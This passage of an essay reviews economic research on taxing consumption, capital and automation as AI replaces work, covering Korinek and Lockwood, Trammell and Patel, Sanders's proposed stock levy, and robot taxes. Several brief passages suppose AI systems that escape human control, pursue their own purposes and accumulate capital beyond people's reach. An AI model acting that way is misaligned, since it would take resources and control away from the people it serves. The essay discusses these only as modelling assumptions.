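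Korinek and Lockwood do not expect any government to do this. A 900 percent tax would make selling meals off the books very profitable and would push people to make things at home. A consumption tax already makes a dishwasher more expensive but does not tax the time spent washing dishes by hand. People without jobs would have plenty of time, and if they owned capable machines, the machines could cook, sew and build for them without any taxable sale. The loss from such changes in behavior grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so losses that are small at today's rates could become large.

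These problems would also weaken the case for taxing all goods at the same rate. If people evade the tax on some goods, or spend their own time making substitutes, the government can partly compensate by taxing other goods at different rates. Economists see little point in this now because governments keep rates fairly low to avoid discouraging work. Korinek and Lockwood think it might become worthwhile if governments no longer had that reason to keep rates low.

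A new consumption tax causes little economic distortion because it acts partly as a levy on existing wealth, but that levy may also be the hardest part to defend. If the government introduced a 25 percent consumption tax, a retired couple with $500,000 in savings would lose $100,000 in purchasing power, even though they had already paid income tax on the wages they saved. Korinek and Lockwood leave a direct wealth levy out of their policy options because people may see it as expropriation and a government that did it once might do it again, but an unexpected rise in the consumption tax has much the same effect.

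A consumption tax discourages saving if people expect its rate to rise. The argument that it leaves saving alone applies only to a constant rate. Suppose a government announced that it would raise its consumption tax gradually from 25 to 100 percent over 20 years as work declined. Prices including tax would rise by about 2.4 percent a year, so someone who earned 5 percent on her savings would gain only about 2.6 percent a year in purchasing power. For those 20 years, the plan would work like a tax of about 50 percent on the return to saving. To avoid this, the government would have to raise the tax quickly, which would impose the levy on old wealth all at once.

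Korinek and Lockwood find that the government should also tax the normal return to capital when consumption taxes can't be raised high enough. The first few points of such a tax do very little economic harm, and the money they raise goes to people who own less. The best rate is higher if the tax office can't separate ordinary capital from assets in fixed supply, such as land, radio spectrum or orbital slots, because part of the tax then falls on rent, where it does no harm. The old advice against taxing the normal return therefore depends on how well consumption taxes work in practice.

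### Whether to change taxes now

In *The future of tax policy*, a Brookings article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend shifting from labor taxes to consumption taxes and updating consumption taxes to cover AI services. They would tax these services when consumers buy them, but would not tax the chips and robots that firms use in production. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an economic council that advises Anthropic, but Anthropic had no say in the article.

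Consumption taxes often fall hardest on poorer people, who spend a larger share of their income. Korinek and Lockwood reply that a government can tax each person on income minus net saving, at rates that rise with the amount spent. Someone who earned $300,000 and saved $100,000 would pay tax on $200,000. A wealthy person would pay high rates if she spent heavily and little tax if she reinvested her fortune.

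In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment on their paper, the Harvard economist Weinzierl (2025) sees less need for preparation. Most rich countries already have value-added taxes. In the United States, many people can deduct what they save for retirement, so for most households the income tax already resembles a progressive tax on consumption. Weinzierl also thinks that in a much richer economy, fairly low rates would pay for the government and its transfers. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that raising all American tax revenue from consumption today would take a rate of about 37.5 percent. That is not especially low, but it would replace every other tax, and it is far below the rates that would equalize incomes in an economy without work.

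Some people favor moving to consumption taxes regardless of how automation affects work. Muresianu, writing for the Tax Foundation, a research group that studies tax policy, supports the move but argues against designing taxes for what he considers outlandish AI scenarios. In the United States, then, the case for consumption taxes does not depend on Korinek and Lockwood's forecast, though the case for the very high rates does.

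### Taxing the capital of AI systems

A consumption tax collects nothing from wealth until someone spends it. An owner with $10 billion who spends $50 million a year would pay $12.5 million under a 25 percent tax, or an eighth of 1 percent of the fortune. Korinek and Lockwood worry that much of the economy might eventually go largely untaxed in this way, because a few people might own most of the AI industry, already have almost everything they want, and reinvest nearly all their profits in data centers and power plants. AI systems might also make more decisions themselves and build up resources for purposes that don't benefit people. A government that wanted a share of this output would have to tax the capital itself, including the normal return.

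Korinek and Lockwood imagine a single AI system that owns all the capital, uses some of the output for its own purposes and reinvests the rest. Each year, the government takes a fixed share of what the system would otherwise reinvest, and people live on that. They compare this to harvesting a tree, because the more people take this year, the less grows for next year. In this model, the best share equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4 percent a year.

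In this version, the best rate does not depend on how fast the capital grows, because Korinek and Lockwood first assume preferences for which two effects of growth cancel out exactly. Faster growth makes it more rewarding to postpone spending, but it also makes people richer later, when they will need extra money less. If people are less willing to postpone spending than those preferences imply, which fits the evidence better, the best rate is higher when growth is fast. It is about 11 percent when capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax.

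Both rates apply to the whole stock of capital, not just the year's profit, so they are much heavier than they look. At 20 percent growth, the 4 percent rate takes about a quarter of each year's growth and the 11 percent rate takes almost two-thirds. At first, people would receive more than two and a half times as much under the higher rate as under the lower rate. But the capital would grow by only 7 percent a year instead of 15, so after about 14 years people would receive more under the lower rate.

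The result also assumes that the AI system doesn't react to the tax. Korinek and Lockwood give it goals that lead it to use the same share of output for its own purposes whatever the tax rate. If it used more for itself to avoid the tax, or if its owners moved it to another country, the government would collect less and the best rate would probably be lower.

If people still control the AI, Weinzierl thinks taxing capital would be less of a break with the past than the theory implies, because most countries already tax dividends, interest and corporate profits. He thinks they do so partly because people accept an economic system more readily when its winners pay, and he expects this reason to grow stronger if the owners of AI become extremely rich. He adds that discouraging some investment would matter little in a world of abundance. He also asks why an AI that people no longer control would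 let anyone tax it. Korinek and Lockwood's calculation is therefore most useful for AI companies with human owners who spend little, since governments can tax those owners through ordinary law.

### What to do for people without jobs

Weinzierl thinks the harder problem is what happens to people who lose their work. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government can help people only through a universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount. Weinzierl suspects that this would be of limited help to a society going through such a change. He would consider large wage subsidies, including for tasks that people find meaningful but nobody pays for today, and public investment in new fields, such as space, that might create jobs.

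In separate work, Korinek and Megan Juelfs find that a government should make payments depend on work only if work does some good that people ignore when they decide whether to work. Work might keep communities connected and politics stable, for example, or give people's days a structure that they undervalue. Otherwise, people are better off if they can take the money and choose for themselves whether to work.

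If the benefits of work that Korinek and Juelfs describe are large, taxes that discourage work would remain costly even in an economy that no longer needed work to produce output. Taxation has a low cost in Korinek and Lockwood's economy without work only if those benefits are small or people find them outside a job.

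## The case for taxing capital or spreading its ownership

A consumption tax collects money from rich people only when they spend, so a family that reinvests nearly everything can grow richer for generations. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predict that once machines can do all the work, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest when that happened, or to their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily. They don't predict when machines will reach that point.

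### Why saving by the rich used to help workers

Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute a great deal. Rich people save a larger share of their income than poor people and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past, because he underestimated how far the return on capital falls as people accumulate more of it.

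Suppose an economy produces $30, of which $20 goes to workers and $10 to the owners of $100 worth of capital, a return of 10 percent. The owners save until they have $120. Because there are no more workers to use the extra capital, the return might fall to 8 percent. The owners then earn only $9.60, and wages rise to about $22 because each worker has more equipment. Capital and labor are gross complements in this case, since adding capital lowers capital's share of income. If the return fell only to 9 percent, the owners would earn $10.80 and wages would rise to about $21. Capital and labor would then be gross substitutes, since capital's share would rise.

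Most evidence suggests that capital and labor have been complements. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found this result robust for the United States. Capital also tends to receive a smaller share of income in countries with more capital per worker. Saving by the rich has therefore tended to limit inequality between owners and workers.

If robots could build and run other robots, adding more of them would not require more workers. The return on capital would stay high however many robots there were, so owners who saved more would earn more, and capital's share of income would climb toward 100 percent. Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can make every product or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work and might even earn high wages, but wages would be a tiny share of a very large total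 income.

### How the largest fortunes pull ahead

The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, if everyone has the same, to 1, if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of those shares, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, and the poorer half own 1 percent.

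If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. But about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes, and better robots do not make an ordinary house earn more. Income would probably come to be distributed like company ownership instead, which Trammell and Patel suggest would mean a coefficient of perhaps 0.95. The highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

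That figure assumes that everyone saves the same share of income and earns the same return. If some families save more, the gap keeps widening, and it widens faster when returns are high. Suppose two families start with equal wealth, and one reinvests 80 percent of its return while the other reinvests half. After 30 years, the first family is about one and a half times as rich as the second if the return is 5 percent, and almost five times as rich if it is 20 percent.

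Rich investors can also buy assets that others can't. Many young companies grow fastest while they are private, when usually only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel expect this share to keep rising because more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess. They accept that AI might help smaller investors buy in by making such companies easier to value or by making it cheaper to pool small savings.

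Founders who were not born rich have also kept wealth moving between families. Trammell and Patel think this would stop once existing owners could buy machines to do the entrepreneurs' work. Young people would have no wages to save, so their wealth would depend on what they inherited. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been importing equipment that makes their workers more productive.

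### What a tax on capital would cost

Trammell and Patel want governments to coordinate on taxing capital at high, progressive rates. They think full automation would make redistribution politically easier, because nobody would need to be rewarded for working hard and people tend to see income from inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. But they also think a tax on capital would do much more economic damage under full automation than it does now.

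Today, a tax that reduces saving leaves the economy with fewer machines, but growth continues because technology keeps improving. When machines alone produce everything, saving determines how fast the economy grows. Suppose owners earn 20 percent a year, spend 4 percent of their wealth and reinvest the rest. The economy then grows by 16 percent a year and is 19 times as large after 20 years. If the government takes a quarter of the return and pays it to people who spend it, growth falls to 11 percent and the economy is 8 times as large after 20 years.

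Trammell and Patel say taxing capital would be "worth doing anyway" for anyone who wants to limit inequality, because they see almost no other way to do it. They narrowed this claim in notes added in January 2026, writing that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, could make people's spending more equal without discouraging saving. But it would leave ownership of companies, and the power that comes with it, in a few hands. The case for taxing capital itself therefore depends on caring about who owns it as well as about living standards.

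They think taxes on large inheritances would do less to discourage saving, because people seem to care less about money they leave to their heirs than about money they will spend themselves. About half of what people leave is money they had saved in case they lived longer. Taxes on land and other natural resources would not discourage saving or drive anything abroad. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of income, the most a government could collect from them, so such taxes could not reduce inequality much.

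The tax would have to be global because a robot factory, needing no local workers, could be built almost anywhere. Fast growth would also speed up the movement of capital. If one of two equal countries raised its tax and investors put all their new money into the other, the second country would have twice as much capital as the first after about eight years at a 5 percent return, or about seven months at a 100 percent return. Trammell and Patel admit that the country that attracted the most capital might soon become too powerful for others to punish, and they call the hope that AI will help countries cooperate "tenuous."

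### Who pays the tax while people still have jobs

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that automation may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would reach 100 percent. He sees two ways that could happen. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people, so that people had no advantage in any task. Or capital could grow forever, so that its income far exceeded wages even though people still earned something.

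Capital can grow forever only if the next machine always earns enough to cover its loss of value and compensate savers for waiting. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because newer models replace it, and that savers might need another 3 percent. Each additional dollar of machines would then have to produce at least 33 cents a year, however many machines already existed. If the return fell below that, capital would stop growing and its share of income might settle at 70 or 80 percent.

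Most of that 30 percent is a weaker obstacle than Albrecht suggests. A chip becomes obsolete because next year's chip does more for the same money, so the same spending buys more computing power then. Only physical wear destroys capacity. His point about land, energy and other scarce inputs is stronger, since a shortage of any of them could reduce returns. He says he has no idea what the end point will be, and his objection to the tax concerns the decades before it.

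Albrecht assumes, as Judd did, that savers need a fixed return after tax. Suppose they need 5 percent and the economy has $100 trillion of capital. If the government taxes capital at 2 percent of its value each year, firms have to earn 7 percent on it before tax, so they use less of it. The table shows the yearly result for different reductions in capital, once the economy has adjusted.

| Capital after the tax | Tax revenue | Fall in wages | Workers' loss if they get all the revenue | Owners' income |
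|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $4 trillion, down from $5 trillion |
| $50 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $2.5 trillion, down from $5 trillion |

Workers lose more than they receive in both cases. Their losses are larger when machines can easily replace people, which is the situation that worries Trammell and Patel, because firms then cut back further. International cooperation would not prevent these losses, because savers who cannot move their money abroad can still spend it instead of investing it.

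The tax still reduces inequality in this example, because the owners lose far more than the workers do. Albrecht is partly answering a different question from Trammell and Patel. His objection is strong if the aim is to make workers better off, but the tax does work as a way to keep the owners from pulling too far ahead, although it leaves everyone poorer.

Three points weaken Albrecht's objection. First, capital takes years to shrink and workers gain in the meantime, which is why Straub and Werning could find high taxes on capital worthwhile. Second, some of the return to capital is rent, which owners would still earn if taxes took more of it. Third, the revenue could go to everyone, so people who had lost their jobs and no longer earned wages would gain. If labor's share fell to almost nothing, there would be hardly any wages left to lose, and the main cost would be the slower growth that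 Trammell and Patel describe.

### What the argument takes for granted

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees in *Dos Capital* that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions but thinks several of those assumptions are implausible. He points out that Trammell and Patel assume people will remain the main owners of capital, will invest sensibly alongside much more capable machines, and will have a government that can collect taxes. They also assume that property rights will hold however large the fortunes become. If AI systems could own property, he argues, they would earn the best returns and end up with nearly everything, so inequality among people would be a minor concern.

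These are fair objections to the essay as a forecast. They matter less for a period when people still own the companies and courts still enforce the law. In the rest of his reply, Mowshowitz accepts the assumptions for the sake of argument and asks how much tax would be needed. He thinks a very small tax would make everyone rich, if the government could enforce it.

The arithmetic supports Mowshowitz. American output is roughly $30 trillion a year. If AI multiplied it tenfold, a tax of 5 percent of output would pay each of about 340 million people some $44,000 a year. This would barely reduce the gap between the richest people and everyone else. Mowshowitz does not mind a very large gap in itself, and he says he would happily accept a much richer life while other people owned galaxies. But he takes seriously the risk that very rich people will turn their wealth into political power.

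Trammell and Patel share this concern. They argue that keeping ownership widespread is presumably the main reason to have private property at all in an automated economy, since otherwise the state might as well own all the capital and share the income equally. State ownership would not have to mean central planning, because AI managers could still compete and respond to prices.

### Giving people the capital itself

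A government could also give people capital and let them live on what it earns. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compare such schemes by how much control they give citizens. A universal basic income gives them almost none. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns and can vote the shares, and it can pay the dividends to citizens, as Alaska does. Universal basic capital gives each person shares, with votes and dividends that continue even if the company moves.

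Trammell and Ho take the idea to an extreme, imagining that citizens could also switch off some of the machines, which would give them something like workers' current power to strike. They think many people may be too pessimistic in worrying that a government might stop paying a basic income once it no longer needed its citizens' work. They point out that every developed country already pays large sums to elderly and disabled people who do not work.

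Trammell and Ho give three reasons for a government to hand out capital rather than cash, which people could use to buy shares themselves. People might save too little or invest badly. Concentrated ownership could endanger everyone, so a person who held shares would also be protecting her neighbors. And a large public fund might manage money more cheaply and invest in private companies that small investors cannot. They leave aside how the government would pay for any of these schemes.

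Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare universal basic capital with a basic income funded by taxing capital. They conclude that these are the two policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently. If the basic income rises in line with income from capital, both can produce the same distribution of income after tax.

Growiec and colleagues favor basic capital over a basic income funded by a capital tax for practical reasons. Payments from basic capital rise automatically as capital grows, whereas owners who paid a capital tax would have a reason to hide their wealth, move it abroad or lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly. Growiec and colleagues call this part of their argument speculative. They also say people must not be able to sell or accumulate their basic capital, because trading would concentrate ownership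 again.

Their conclusion depends on hardware staying scarce. They divide production into physical capital, which includes robots and computing hardware, and thinking, which people or AI can do, and they assume that each needs the other. AI software is easy to copy, so thinking becomes plentiful, while firms still have to build every chip and robot. The owners of hardware then earn nearly all income, and the owners of AI software eventually earn almost none. But if a few companies could keep their best AI models exclusive, their profits might last much longer than this analysis implies, and a scheme limited to shares in hardware would miss them. Shares in all large companies would avoid the need to guess which owners will profit.

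Growiec and colleagues write that a basic income is neutral for inequality before counting the taxes that pay for it, because an equal payment does not change the variance of incomes. But the payment is neutral only for gaps measured in dollars. If one person has $20 and another has $180, giving each of them $50 leaves the gap at $160, but the richer person goes from having nine times as much to about three times as much. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0.27.

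Their own measure divides each person's income by the average, so an equal payment reduces inequality by that measure too. They concede that the Gini coefficient would be "slightly affected," but it would fall by the payment's share of average income, which is a third in this example. Part of the reduction in inequality therefore comes from the basic income itself, however it is funded, although a tax that falls mainly on rich owners adds to the effect.

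Their model leaves out people's saving decisions, so it shows how far each policy reduces inequality but not how much each reduces output. It therefore cannot show that spreading ownership reduces output less than taxing capital does.

### Taking shares from their first owners

The shares that a government would give away already have owners, so the cost depends on how the government gets them. The Hoover Institution points out that Norway built its fund from oil revenue and that Canada's public pension fund invests compulsory contributions from workers and employers, and neither country took half of its existing companies.

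Senator Bernie Sanders wants the United States to do something similar with AI. He argues in his op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (2026) that AI companies built their models from books, art, code and conversations that belong to everyone, so the public should share in the profits as Norwegians do from oil. The comparison is imperfect because Norway's oil was already there to extract, while AI models also required a great deal of private investment, and their owners will have to keep investing to stay ahead.

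Under a bill proposed by Sanders, AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent in stock (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The shares would go to a public fund that could not sell them. Each year, Congress could spend 5 percent of their average value on direct payments, health care, education and housing. Sanders estimates that the first payments would be about $1,000 a person. The bill is unlikely to pass because Republicans control Congress. However, Fortune (2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans in a June survey favored making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. President Trump and OpenAI have also supported some form of public stake.

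The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz developed the idea behind the bill in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more and give them to the fund. This would halve each existing shareholder's stake in the company, so the cost would fall mainly on them. If ownership of AI companies resembled that of public companies in general, the richest 10 percent of households would bear about 93 percent of the cost.

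A tax of this kind could do little economic harm if it happened only once and nobody had expected it, because the investment has already taken place. Afterwards, the fund would pay half the cost of each new project and take half the profit, so a project that would have earned private shareholders 10 percent would still earn them 10 percent. For the same reason, a corporate tax does not discourage investment when firms can deduct the full cost immediately.

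Taking half of today's leading companies would probably discourage investment in the next generation. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 20 start-ups and expects one stake to grow to $30 million. If the government took half of that company when its sales passed the threshold, the fund would get back $15 million of the $20 million it had spent, so it would probably not invest. Founders would lose half the reward for their effort, the problem Jones emphasizes in his work on top tax rates. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that the bill would probably reach well beyond the leading AI companies, and that government directors would bring bad incentives into the boardroom.

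A government could reduce this cost by promising never to repeat the tax, but investors would have little reason to believe the promise, especially if the first tax had been popular. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to base each company's contribution on its sales in the country, so that a company could not reduce it by moving its headquarters. The tax could still discourage people from starting companies.

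The government could instead buy shares at the market price. This would not scare investors away, but the money would have to come from taxes or borrowing, with their usual costs. The price would already include the profits that investors expected from AI, so the public would gain only if AI turned out to be more profitable than they expected. Such a fund would mainly insure the public against a future in which most income goes to the owners of AI. It would transfer little from the companies' current owners.

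Voluntary contributions of shares would avoid the damage to incentives. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that the Trump administration and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have been discussing such an arrangement. They call it a form of corruption, in which companies would give up shares in exchange for lighter regulation. They also expect the shares to carry no voting rights.

However the fund gets its shares, it has to grow as fast as private wealth to keep its portion of all capital. Suppose it starts with half of all capital, returns are 20 percent, and private owners reinvest enough for their wealth to grow by 16 percent a year. If the fund pays out everything it earns, it will own about 5 percent of capital after 20 years. If it pays out only 5 percent of its value each year, it will own about 46 percent. Growiec and colleagues' claim that basic capital keeps pace automatically holds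 only if someone reinvests most of the income. If citizens received all of it and spent it, the economy would also grow more slowly, as it would under a tax on capital.

Sanders's 5 percent limit would preserve the fund but would keep the payments small at first. Bearer-Friend and Polcz value the public's half at about $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, roughly his $1,000 a person. He expects the money to come from dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividends on their half, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. Sanders acknowledges that many of them do not yet make a profit. If the government used its votes to demand dividends anyway, the companies would have to take the money from their spending on research and data centers.

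## The case for taxing automation itself

Taxes on capital fall on the owners of machines, whether or not the machines replace workers. Some economists and politicians would rather tax that replacement, through a levy on robots, AI or layoffs. The main objection is a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971. It supports production efficiency, the principle that taxes should not change how firms combine inputs. Diamond and Mirrlees showed that even a government that has to rely on taxes that discourage work should tax people's income or spending rather than firms' inputs.

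Suppose a warehouse can move its goods with a machine that uses $80 a day in materials and power, or with a worker who costs $100 a day and could earn the same elsewhere. A 30 percent tax on machines raises the machine's price to $104, so the warehouse keeps the worker. The job then uses $100 of resources instead of $80, and the government collects nothing because the warehouse doesn't buy the machine. Without the tax, the warehouse would save $20 a day. The government could tax that money once it became someone's income or spending, and use the revenue to help the worker.

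Nakatani and Miyamoto found that the best tax on robots was zero, which fits this principle. But as Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles explain in *Should Robots be Taxed?* (2017), the theorem holds only if the government has enough different taxes to influence every relative price. It would have to tax a machinist and a programmer at different rates even when they earned the same. The theorem also assumes that the government sets its other taxes as well as it can and that firms keep no untaxed monopoly profits. No real tax system meets these conditions. Supporters of an automation tax therefore argue either that its benefits justify some lost output, or that it would not reduce output because firms already automate too much.

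### Taxing robots to narrow wage gaps

Guerreiro and colleagues accept that a robot tax wastes output and ask whether it can still be worthwhile. Their model has routine workers, whom robots can replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. As robots get cheaper, the wage gap between the two groups grows. As in Mirrlees's model, the government sees only what people earn.

Suppose a routine worker earns $20 an hour and an engineer earns $50. The routine worker makes $800 in a 40-hour week, which the engineer could make in 16 hours. If the government is very generous to people who earn $800, the engineer may cut her hours to qualify. Suppose a robot tax then raises the routine wage to $21 and lowers the engineer's to $48. The routine worker makes $840, and the engineer would have to work 17.5 hours to match that. Cutting her hours is less tempting, so the government can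 give routine workers a little more without losing the taxes she pays. The best robot tax balances this gain, and the narrower wage gap, against the output lost because of the tax.

With the model matched to American data, the best robot tax rate is 7 percent in the first decade, 3 percent in the second, 1 percent in the third and zero after that. In this model, workers who have already chosen a routine occupation cannot change it, but young people can still choose. Once the older workers retire, a tax that kept routine pay high would mainly encourage young people to train for jobs that robots were about to take. Guerreiro and colleagues report that other economists, using different models, also found that small robot taxes were best.

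A government would find it hard to end a temporary robot tax on schedule, because every later decade would have its own routine workers who were too old to retrain and would benefit from the tax. If young people expected the tax to continue, they would have less reason to learn skills for non-routine work, so the plan works only if they believe the government's promise to end it.

Bill Gates made a different argument in 2017, when he proposed taxing robots to replace the revenue lost when people stop earning wages. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, automation raises total tax revenue, so there is no overall loss to replace. But automation increases deficits in Bastani and colleagues' model of Europe, which suggests that the effect on public finances depends on how heavily a country taxes income from capital.

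### When AI replaces office work

Robots mostly replace routine manual and clerical work, whereas AI can replace work that pays much better. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) assumes that AI lowers the pay of office workers relative to that of manual workers, while traditional machines do the opposite. AI therefore narrows the wage gap as long as office workers earn more. In that case, the reasoning behind a tax on robots supports subsidizing AI and taxing traditional machines.

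If AI keeps improving, office pay could fall below manual pay. Growiec and colleagues find that the government should then tax AI and subsidize both traditional machines and manual work. They describe this turning point as the moment when office workers start to consider manual jobs, but nobody in their model can change occupation. The turning point instead depends on pay. It comes when manual workers become the better-off group and AI starts to widen the pay gap instead of narrowing it.

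They do not calculate any tax rates. A government that followed their advice would have to subsidize AI while AI was pushing down office workers' pay, which would be hard to defend to those who had been laid off. Because the model has no separate group of owners, it covers only inequality among workers and leaves out the gap between workers and owners, which most worries Trammell and Patel.

### When firms automate too much

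A tax on automation need not reduce output if firms are replacing workers where doing so does not benefit society. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that the US tax system encourages such automation by taxing labor more heavily than machines.

Suppose a worker costs her employer $30 an hour. The study estimates the tax on labor at 25.5 percent, so she keeps $22.35. It also assumes that people's next best option is worth about 15 percent less to them than their job, since workers who lose a job tend to earn that much less afterwards. She would therefore do the work for about $19. If a machine can do it for $29, nearly all of which pays for real materials, energy and capital, the employer saves $1 by buying one. But society has spent $29 to replace time worth $19, so it is $10 worse off. The employer gains $1, while the government loses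 $7.65 in tax and the worker loses $3.35.

The size of this bias depends heavily on how quickly firms can deduct the cost of equipment. Acemoglu and colleagues put the effective tax rate on equipment and software at about 20 percent in 2000 and 10 percent in the 2010s. The 5 percent rate that Michel disputes dates from a 2017 law that let firms deduct the full cost at once. A firm that borrows to buy equipment can also deduct the interest, which can push its tax rate on the equipment below zero. The full deduction began to shrink after 2022, but Congress restored it in 2025. The effective rate is probably back near 5 percent, which would make the gap between the tax rates on labor and equipment about 20 percentage points, up from about 15 in the 2010s.

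Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists this deduction among the ways the tax code helps pay for the AI boom. He notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Part of that is tax delayed to later years, since a firm that deducts a data center's whole cost this year has none of that cost left to deduct later.

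Acemoglu and colleagues took the tax system of the 2010s and calculated what would happen if the government raised the same revenue in better ways.

| Policy | Tax on labor | Tax on capital | Automation tax | Change in employment | Change in labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax system of the 2010s | 25.5% | 10% | none | | |
| Best taxes on labor and capital | 18.22% | 26.65% | none | +4.02% | +0.78 points |
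| Automation tax only | 25.5% | 10% | 10.15% | +1.14% | +1.93 points |
| Automation tax and lower capital tax | 25.5% | 8.39% | 12.9% | +1.59% | +2.44 points |

"Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" finds no reason for a separate automation tax when labor and capital are taxed at the best rates, as Diamond and Mirrlees would predict. An automation tax helps only when the government can't correct those rates. It would apply only to machines doing jobs in which people still have the advantage. At a rate of 10.15 percent, the employer in the example would buy the machine only if it cost less than about $27 an hour.

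Well-being improves much less than employment, because the people who gain jobs give up time they valued. Even the best taxes raise well-being by the equivalent of only 0.38 percent of consumption.

The result depends on how much less capital people would supply if the government taxed it more. Acemoglu and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.65, drawn from studies of wealth taxes in small European economies. By their formula, the tax system of the 2010s is biased against labor if this elasticity is below about 2.8. Judd and Albrecht in effect assume that it is infinite, which makes the best tax on the normal return zero. So people who disagree about how much capital responds to tax also disagree about whether American firms automate too much.

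The estimated tax rate on labor may also be too high, because it counts the whole 15.3 percent payroll tax even though workers receive pensions and health coverage partly in return. Counting only half of the payroll tax would reduce the rate to roughly 19 percent, which would narrow the gap but not close it. Moving to consumption taxes would not close it either, since they also discourage work and leave the normal return to machines untaxed.

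An automation tax would be hard to collect because a tax office cannot easily tell which machines do work that people could have done almost as well. The same AI system may replace one lawyer and help another take on more cases. Cutting the payroll tax would avoid this problem, though the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

### Workers who cannot borrow and firms with market power

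Firms may automate too much for reasons unrelated to tax. The economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi show that this can happen when displaced workers cannot borrow while they look for new work. Automation tends to reduce workers' income early, while its benefits build up over years. Suppose it costs a worker $10,000 this year and will bring her $15,000 in ten years. At an interest rate of 3 percent, the later gain is worth about $11,200 today, so the change looks worthwhile. But if she has to borrow on a credit card at 20 percent, the later gain is worth only about $2,400 to her. Firms decide using the lower rate and ignore her higher one.

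Slowing automation would help a displaced worker, but so would a cheap loan or better unemployment insurance, and neither of those would hold back machines that displace nobody. The argument for a tax is strongest when a government can't get that kind of help to people quickly enough.

Market power is another possible reason to tax automation. *For the Benefit of All* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Andrew Berg and colleagues, presents a model in which automation comes with greater corporate market power. Firms with little competition keep prices high and produce less. If automation makes this worse, a tax that restrains automation reduces output by less than Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem suggests. Berg and colleagues conclude that governments cannot avoid the trade-off between equality and efficiency, but can reduce inequality with little or no loss of output. If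 market power is the problem, though, stronger competition policy would address it more directly.

### Laid-off workers as lost customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that automation can make even the owners of firms worse off, because the workers they lay off are also customers.

Suppose an industry has seven equal firms, with numbers that match an example in their paper. A worker costs $100 a day and AI can do her job for $30, so a firm saves $70 by replacing her. She recovers 30 percent of her pay through a new job or benefits and loses the other $70. She spent half of her pay on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales, or $5 per firm. The firm that laid her off gains $65, but the seven firms together gain only $35.

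Each further job costs more to automate, and a firm stops when the extra cost uses up its gain. With these numbers, firms automate almost twice as many jobs as would be most profitable for them as a group. No firm can fix this by holding back, since it would still lose sales when the others automated. A single firm that owned the whole industry would count the full $35 loss and stop at the most profitable point, so more competition makes the problem worse. A tax of $30 on each automated job would make every firm take the whole loss into account.

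Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that neither a universal basic income nor a tax on profits would have the same effect as a tax on automation. A basic income raises spending by the same amount whether or not a firm automates, and a profits tax reduces the rewards of every choice by the same proportion. Under their formula, however, the problem disappears if displaced workers recover all their lost pay. Generous wage insurance could therefore achieve much of what the automation tax would, although it would reduce people's incentive to find new jobs.

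The argument depends on what happens to the money that firms stop paying in wages. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry, and nobody receives the $30 paid for AI. If owners spent half of the $70 saving there, as workers do with their pay, they would spend $35 and exactly replace the lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that part of the problem remains even then, once automation has setup costs. But their model treats those costs as money that nobody receives. In reality, the contractor who installs the system and the company that makes the chips receive that money and can spend it. If everyone who received the money spent the same share of it in the industry, moving it from one group to another could not reduce sales.

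Rich owners do save more than workers, so some spending may be lost. But saving reduces total demand only if nobody borrows it to invest. If it pays for data centers, the people who build them have wages to spend. A central bank can also cut interest rates when demand is weak. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the problem would be worse in a model with several industries, because a laid-off worker buys less from all of them. That is true, but the owners' spending would also reach all of them.

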